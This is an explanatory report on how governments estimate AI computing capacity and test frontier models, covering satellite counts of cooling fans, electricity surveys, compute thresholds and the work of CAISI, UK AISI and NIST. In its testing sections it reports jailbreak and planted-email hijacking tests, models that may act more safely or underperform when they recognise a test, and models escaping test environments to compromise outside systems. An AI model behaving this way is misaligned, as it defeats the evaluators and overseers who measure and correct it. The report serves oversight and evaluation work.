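GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations. This is the easier calculation if the developer publishes both numbers, but frontier developers have largely stopped doing so, and a government must then estimate computing power from the hardware used.

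### What officials can learn without asking

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and export-licence records | Chips crossing a border, their value and the stated buyer | Smuggled or resold chips; AI servers that share a customs code with ordinary ones |
| Electricity connections | Location and maximum power of large sites | Power that a site generates for itself; whether the computers run AI |
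| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, signs of operation | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
| Building and air-quality permits | Planned buildings, backup generators | Changes of plan; places that publish no permits |
| Company accounts | Spending on equipment, long-term leases | The split between sites, customers and models |
| Developers and cloud companies | Exact chip counts, utilisation, length and purpose of each run | Whatever they leave out |

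The source in the last row is the only one that requires cooperation, but also the only one that covers utilisation and the length of a run. The other sources measure capacity, which is how much training a site could do. A site large enough for the 90-day run above may have been used during those 90 days to answer customers' questions instead of training a model.

AI developers rarely disclose their computing capacity voluntarily. Epoch AI found that OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over time. OpenAI's figures were about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

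### Counting fans in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI, whose FrontierMath benchmark OpenAI paid for, also runs a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff get from a photograph to a number of chips. They find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling units, backup generators and usually an electrical substation. The staff then count the cooling units and measure their fans. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw:

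IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If nobody has said which chips a site contains, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. It thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. But it tuned its model on some of the same cases it uses to test the model, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts,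 which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

Western officials cannot compel Huawei to answer questions about its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI published an estimate for it in November 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Satellite pictures showed coloured smears over some of the fans, which meant that the fans were turning, and what looked like water vapour above one building.

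Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts three of the buildings as operational by August and projects the fourth for late December. To account for partly empty racks, it applies the district's reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which leaves 170 megawatts in use. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye inferred that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The site's estimated computing capacity was equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

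Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger's share runs from about 3% to 12%. The comparison also dates quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. An official can safely conclude that Horinger is far smaller, but shouldn't base a policy on the 7% figure. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

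Although the method uses satellite pictures, it also depends on information from industry. Huawei's documents indicated that the campus was for AI, and its disclosures supplied the speed of the chips. If the company had exaggerated that speed, the estimate would be too high by the same proportion.

The larger problem in estimating a national or global total is incomplete coverage. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and may add up to a lot of capacity. A government could cover its own country better by adding permits, customs records and grid connections that outsiders can't see. But it would need its own image analysts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Epoch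 AI does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

### Reading the electricity meter

An energy statistics office can ask for the power figure instead of inferring it from fans. The United States has barely begun to do this. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centres there and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA 2026). In a letter to senators, the head of EIA called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

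The agency proposed that survey on 27 November. It would run once a year from 2027 and cover every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses. The notice does not specify whether companies will have to answer. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

The 1-megawatt threshold is low enough to capture a site that could perform 10²⁶ operations in a practical time. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a 1-megawatt site can hold about 700. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 11 years to perform that many operations.

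Electricity suppliers may be a better source than data centres because they have no AI models to promote. On 1 December Congress passed a bill telling the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which electricity companies fill in, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The federal energy regulator has also approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, including in the area of PJM, a grid operator. PJM had proposed a register for its own purposes. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that the plan covered 13 states and would allow cuts to large users' power during shortages. To make such cuts, PJM would need to know where each site is and how much power it draws.

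The European Union started earlier. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use and other figures to a European database, where the public can see only totals.

The American survey would also publish only totals. A confidentiality law restricts the answers to statistical purposes, so the EIA could not tell the agency that tests AI models which sites to ask about, even if it had a record of every large AI site in the country. This protection probably makes companies more willing to answer honestly, but a government that wants to supervise particular developers needs another source, such as the grid operators' registers.

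Until the survey produces results, American officials have to rely on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres will use 649 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Smith and colleagues work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory, but their calculation starts from equipment shipments and uses input data from the commercial research firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. Those firms have less reason than an AI developer to favour a particular answer, but the estimate is still hard for others to check because the data are private.

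A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 American data centres use about 82 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026), but that figure can't be compared directly with a total for the whole country. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper in favour of compulsory reporting, notes that published estimates for a single chatbot request range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. The proposed survey would not settle this, because a site's electricity use has to be divided by the number of requests, which only the AI companies know.

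### Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Lawmakers have also used compute to decide which developers must report to government. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but nobody knows what the model can do until later. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies the paperwork. The threshold selects models for closer examination but does not establish whether they are dangerous.

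President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the American threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the federal government about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the theoretical speed of the 100,000 chips in the example above. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, no model had passed 10²⁶, so the order was meant for the next generation.

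Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for quarterly reports. California's SB 53 uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, low enough to include models of GPT-4's size. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission and take on further duties. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold.

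It may have to, because hardware has grown so fast. The table assumes that an entire site trains one model at 40% utilisation:

| Site | Peak operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100,000-chip example | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3 days | 29 days |
| Horinger | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days | 18 days |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2.4 hours | 1 day |

A training run larger than any known in 2023 would now take one day of Colossus 2's full capacity, though no company is likely to use it this way. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and warns that such counts will probably be too low because models well behind the frontier get less attention and are less well documented.

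A single compute threshold can't serve for long both to monitor the few leading developers and to catch models with a particular skill, such as helping to make a pathogen. To monitor the leading developers, officials should raise the threshold as hardware improves, or they will get too many reports on ordinary models. To catch models with a particular skill, they should lower it over time, because better training methods let later developers reach the same skill with less compute.

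### What a compute figure leaves out

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows that better methods can make up for less compute. The company says it used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks, so an official who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

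Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, so a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model reasons for a million tokens first, the same question takes a thousand times as much compute, and the model may solve problems that the short answer gets wrong. The training compute is the same either way, so a threshold based on it does not capture the difference. Counts of chips and power are more useful, because running a million such tasks at once still requires the hardware.

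Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, weakens thresholds further. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a small model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of its answers would take 4.8 × 10²², about a thousandth as many. The small model won't match the large one in everything, but it may come close in the skill that worries a regulator. The EU's definition partly deals with this by including compute used to generate synthetic training data. But if the answers came from another company's model, the regulator would have to find out where they came from and how much compute went into them.

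Renting makes it hard for a government to tell who is using the computing power it counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software companies Cursor and Reflection also use them. If a developer rents from a data centre abroad, its home country's customs records and electricity statistics will not include the training run. A developer can also split a run among several providers, though this usually makes training slower and more complicated. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without rules like those that require banks to identify their customers.

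Even a perfect count of chips would not show how they were being used. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The same chips can train a chatbot one week and rank advertisements the next. OpenAI's disclosed capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that capacity would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for one enormous training run, 400 runs of 10²⁶ operations each, or a great many answers to customers.

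A cloud company's invoices show which customer used the chips and when, so officials could get this information without going to the developer. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so these cloud companies are not neutral either. Officials still have to ask the developer or test the model to learn what a computing run was for and what the finished model can do.

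## How do governments test AI models, and what limits them?

A government that runs a model itself can measure what the model does without relying on the developer's scores. Public bodies tested other software this way long before chatbots existed, and NIST's face recognition tests are the best-known example.

For its 2019 study of demographic differences in facial recognition, NIST collected 189 programs from 99 developers. It ran them on its own computers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people from police, visa and border records. NIST did not release the photographs, so developers could not have trained their programs on them. It measured how often each program matched photographs of two different people, and how often the program failed to match two photographs of the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian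 faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

Frontier models are harder to test than face recognition programs. A face recognition program has one task, and NIST knows the right answer for every pair of photographs. Its developer also wants to take part, because a good result helps it sell to police and border agencies. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, many of which have no single right answer, and a high score on a hacking test may subject its developer to new obligations rather than attract customers.

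### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the American testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) published the method with the results.

The staff first picked nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They fixed the list before seeing any scores, which rules out the selective reporting that inflates company figures. But none of the benchmarks measures medical advice or the ability to persuade people, so a ministry worried about either would learn nothing about it from the results.

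They also needed questions that the developer could not have trained on. CAISI wrote a benchmark called PortBench and keeps it private. A model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. A second benchmark, part of the puzzle collection ARC-AGI-2, has had only limited exposure to outside parties. The other seven benchmarks are public.

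Writing new questions takes time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed by the company Scale AI and the centre. The government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale and the centre announced their collaboration in February 2025 and published DualChem, their first benchmark, 20 months later. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a government may get its unseen questions from a company that is not neutral either.

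CAISI could easily get DeepSeek's model because anyone can download the weights. It ran the model on rented chips and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to make sure that a faulty installation would not cause low scores on other tests. Closed American models run only on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, reports that staff tested versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so the test depended on the developers' cooperation.

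CAISI wanted the safeguards off because it was trying to find the most each model could do, which testers call elicitation. A model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to, and a thief who stole it could remove the refusals. Elicitation also depends on small details. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, had written for it. CAISI gave every model the same supporting software and the same limits on how much text it could process. This makes the scores comparable but may understate the ability of a model that would have done better with more. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these.

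To test the safeguards, the staff left them on and gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of thirty publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. They also tested whether attackers could take control of the model through a planted email or document. For this test, they chose the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, which avoids reporting the luckiest of many results as typical.

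CAISI combined the scores with a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats models as pupils and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On the centre's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek's model would succeed half the time and OpenAI's 93% of the time.

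These numbers compare models only with each other, but an official judging a danger usually needs a comparison with people as well. GPQA-Diamond offers a simple one because it includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Another way is to measure how long a task takes a skilled person. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Neither comparison shows how much a model would help a beginner. Measuring that requires an uplift study with human volunteers, which takes much more time.

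Finally, the staff reported how uncertain the results were. DeepSeek scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 749, plus or minus 46. The 51-point difference has a margin of about 54, so the test could not establish which model was more capable. The margins also don't account for the choice of benchmarks, and a different set of nine might have produced a different ranking.

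### Results for Chinese models

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 3 |
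| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private part (puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The gaps between the two models' scores do not establish that DeepSeek's model had memorised the public questions. The largest gap is on the hacking benchmark, which is also public, although CAISI estimated the 32% score from only part of the tasks. Scores near 100% also leave little room for a gap. GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times DeepSeek's on GPQA-Diamond and 4.4 times DeepSeek's on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a much smaller contrast than that between the gaps of 6 and 33 percentage points. To detect memorisation, CAISI would need matched sets of public and private questions.

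The centre has tested Chinese models since 2025, as the Trump administration directed in its AI Action Plan. The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the American models solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. In November 2025 the centre found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models.

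GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged by about six and four months. Two models are too few to show whether China had been catching up since DeepSeek's eight-month lag. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

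Governments have their own interest in such results. The Commerce Department promotes American technology, so it has reason to welcome a finding that Chinese models lag. One of CAISI's charts shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but includes only those of CAISI's benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged. The same report includes the full table, so readers can see that the models were almost level in mathematics. CAISI also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a slanted chart if a government kept the evaluation secret.

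In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had managed six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. The strongest models are almost certainly better at this, but ten attempts are too few for an official to report that they are seven times as good.

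UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has been given a way in. They tested this in a simulation with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal deliberately built in, so a real company with a security team would be harder to attack. In 41 other tests, based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to take complete control of a program, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

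### Trends and public test beds

UK AISI has used repeated tests to track change over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. In early 2024, models completed about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. For every system they tested, staff also found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. Finding one took experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The capability figures are out of date by now, but the trend is useful to a minister, who can see that safeguards improved but could still be defeated.

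NIST has meanwhile returned to the arrangement it used for face recognition. On 24 July 2026 it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. NIST (2026) invites outside organisations to supply private data and a task, and developers to submit models. It tests the models in a closed environment and publishes each model's name, score and margin of error. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests:

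| Task | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 |
| Spotting public safety events in images | 3,000 |

The programme started with results from one example model and is eventually meant to include hundreds of tests. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do equally well on other data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline to take part. The tests may still be more useful to a hospital or a fire service than another mathematics benchmark, because they use the kind of data these organisations work with. NIST also wants organisations to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for doing so, which NIST released in August.

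### Tests that stop working

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The three mathematics benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation had nearly reached this point. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. Yet mathematics counted for a fifth of the overall result, because CAISI gave its five domains equal weight. A government has to keep replacing its tests, and each replacement interrupts the series of scores it needs for monitoring. CAISI reduces this problem by running old and new benchmarks on overlapping sets of models, so that item response theory can place them all on one scale.

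Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a model could behave more safely during a test than after release. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 test scenarios, the testers will see about two harmful acts, compared with about 20 in 1,000 similar requests from real customers. More scenarios of the same kind won't correct this error, because the model will recognise 90% of those too. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, which may show signs of this recognition. The problem is real, although Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access.

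Capability tests have the same weakness in principle, since a model that recognised a dangerous-skills test might do badly on purpose. Even good elicitation might not reveal this.

Agents, which act on their own over long periods, create further problems for testing. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) consider many existing evaluation practices unsuitable for agents. An agent can get the right result by breaking the rules, and a score based only on the result would still count this as a success. Testing can also cause damage. During an evaluation of hacking ability in July 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August. A public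 body that tests such models needs secure computers and staff to monitor the tests, which adds to the cost.

### Access is not evidence

How much a test can reveal depends on the evaluator's access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and not much time. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared seven days after the model came out, when Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Because of how the company hosted the model, the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 22 days after that model's release. By then the centre could run the weights itself, and its assessment covered nine capability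 benchmarks as well as safeguards and hijacking.

Developers can also withdraw access to closed models. The American centre's agreements with companies are voluntary, so a company that disliked a critical report could withhold its next model or deliver it only a few days before launch. Government testers therefore have the same reason to soften their criticism as researchers who rely on free use of a company's models.

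Major AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) examines how to make these evaluations useful and argues, as its title indicates, that access alone is not evidence. An evaluator could spend a month at a company's offices, test a version that differs from the one on sale, make three attempts at each task and sign an agreement not to publish. The company could then truthfully announce that independent experts had examined its model, but an official would know no more about the danger than before.

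CAISI had no special access when it evaluated DeepSeek, but its result counted as evidence because it took precautions such as fixing the tests in advance and publishing the margins of error. Evaluators need inside access when they are examining something outsiders can't reach, such as an unreleased model or an accident in a company's laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz gave the companies credit for the disclosure, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

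### CAISSI's money and directors

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year, of which CAISI received $10 million, or about 0.5%, according to a letter in which House members (2026) asked for full funding of the agency's AI work. An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026 puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which raises CAISI's total to $15 million. Both imply a UK AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

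The shortage dates from the centre's founding in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped set it up, writes that a consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well and spread common practices on matters such as child safety. Taylor also thinks the founders should have placed evaluation teams inside and alongside the AI companies, but the small staff lacked the money and access to do so.

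The centre has since had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

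The Commerce Department's testing centre has also had little say in decisions within its own field. In 2026 the department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence. No law requires the government or companies to act on the centre's findings.

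A House committee advanced a bill in June that would give the centre a basis in law and make it harder to abolish. The centre's funding could rise to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed the committee to authorise, but that would still be about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

### The end of public reports

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason.

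The centre stopped publishing gradually. The assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, appeared in July and included scores for American models. On the Chrome benchmark, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In August, Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. By November, the Associated Press said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

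Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may have wanted a government tester it already knew, but its request shows that at least one large developer did not see a stronger CAISI as a threat.

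### Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form and the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

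Until then, the Commerce Department had been responsible for evaluation. When it renamed the centre in 2025, it chose the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The NSA has classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack computers, which a civilian centre can't match, so it makes sense for the government to use it. Budd, too, calls the agency's expertise critical, and wants the NSA and the centre to work together.

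The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and an NSA team configures a model so badly that it solves 30% of the tasks when it could have solved 60%. The model would escape the designation. CAISI guarded against this kind of mistake by reproducing a published result and describing its settings, both of which outsiders could check. Under the order, only people at the NSA could discover such a mistake or a badly chosen threshold.

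The federation proposes adding an independent assessor with security clearance. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the agencies and take no money from AI developers. The government would keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies cannot tell why they do or do not qualify. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days. The Defense Department already pays these centres, so they are not independent of the government, but they are independent of AI companies and could catch a badly configured test.

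### Arguments for secrecy

Few people outside government know how the scheme works. Protect Democracy sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

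There are good reasons to keep some details of these tests secret. Criminals could learn from a detailed account of how a model broke into a system. An adversary who knew what a test checks for could train a model to evade it, and published test questions soon end up in training data. Taylor answers that cryptographers faced the same worry decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them because outsiders have tried to break them. Taylor wants a public tier of tests alongside the classified one, starting with biological defence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and wants federal agencies to buy systems that come with evidence from such tests.

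A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works. The comparison holds for test methods but not for test questions, because a benchmark loses its value when developers know the answers. Before the pause, the centre had found a reasonable compromise by describing PortBench and publishing the scores and margins while keeping the tasks private. It is hard to see how a criminal or a foreign spy could exploit the fact that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a public benchmark. Security is a good reason to withhold particular attacks and questions, but a much weaker reason to withhold every score or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

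### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, or to fit the president's view of it.

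Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. After the Mythos and Fable affair this is a serious argument, because independent findings do little good if decision-makers haven't read them. British experience supports it too. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute feeds its results into the work of other agencies.

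Being in the Commerce Department did not protect the centre either, since the administration removed one director and halted its reports while it was there. Where the centre sits matters less than whether its staff can publish a finding that the White House dislikes. An informal reporting line is the worst arrangement, because it leaves no written rule about who may change or delay a report. Formal duties, a fixed term for the director and a right to publish would let CAISSI advise the White House with less risk of becoming part of its press operation.

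### London and Brussels

UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff but, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers. It relies instead on money, skill and good relations. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's findings may have stayed classified or private, so the lists are an incomplete measure of the two bodies' work. But they show that companies will let a well-equipped foreign government test models before release even when no law requires it.

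The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power than UK AISI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation and fine a company that refuses. UK AISI has to persuade developers, and a developer that expects a damaging result can say no. To use its access well, the Commission also needs people who know how to elicit a model's best performance. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so the number can't be compared directly with UK AISI's. The EU's code of practice also leaves room for dispute because, as Charnock and colleagues note, it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

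## What can the law make companies disclose?

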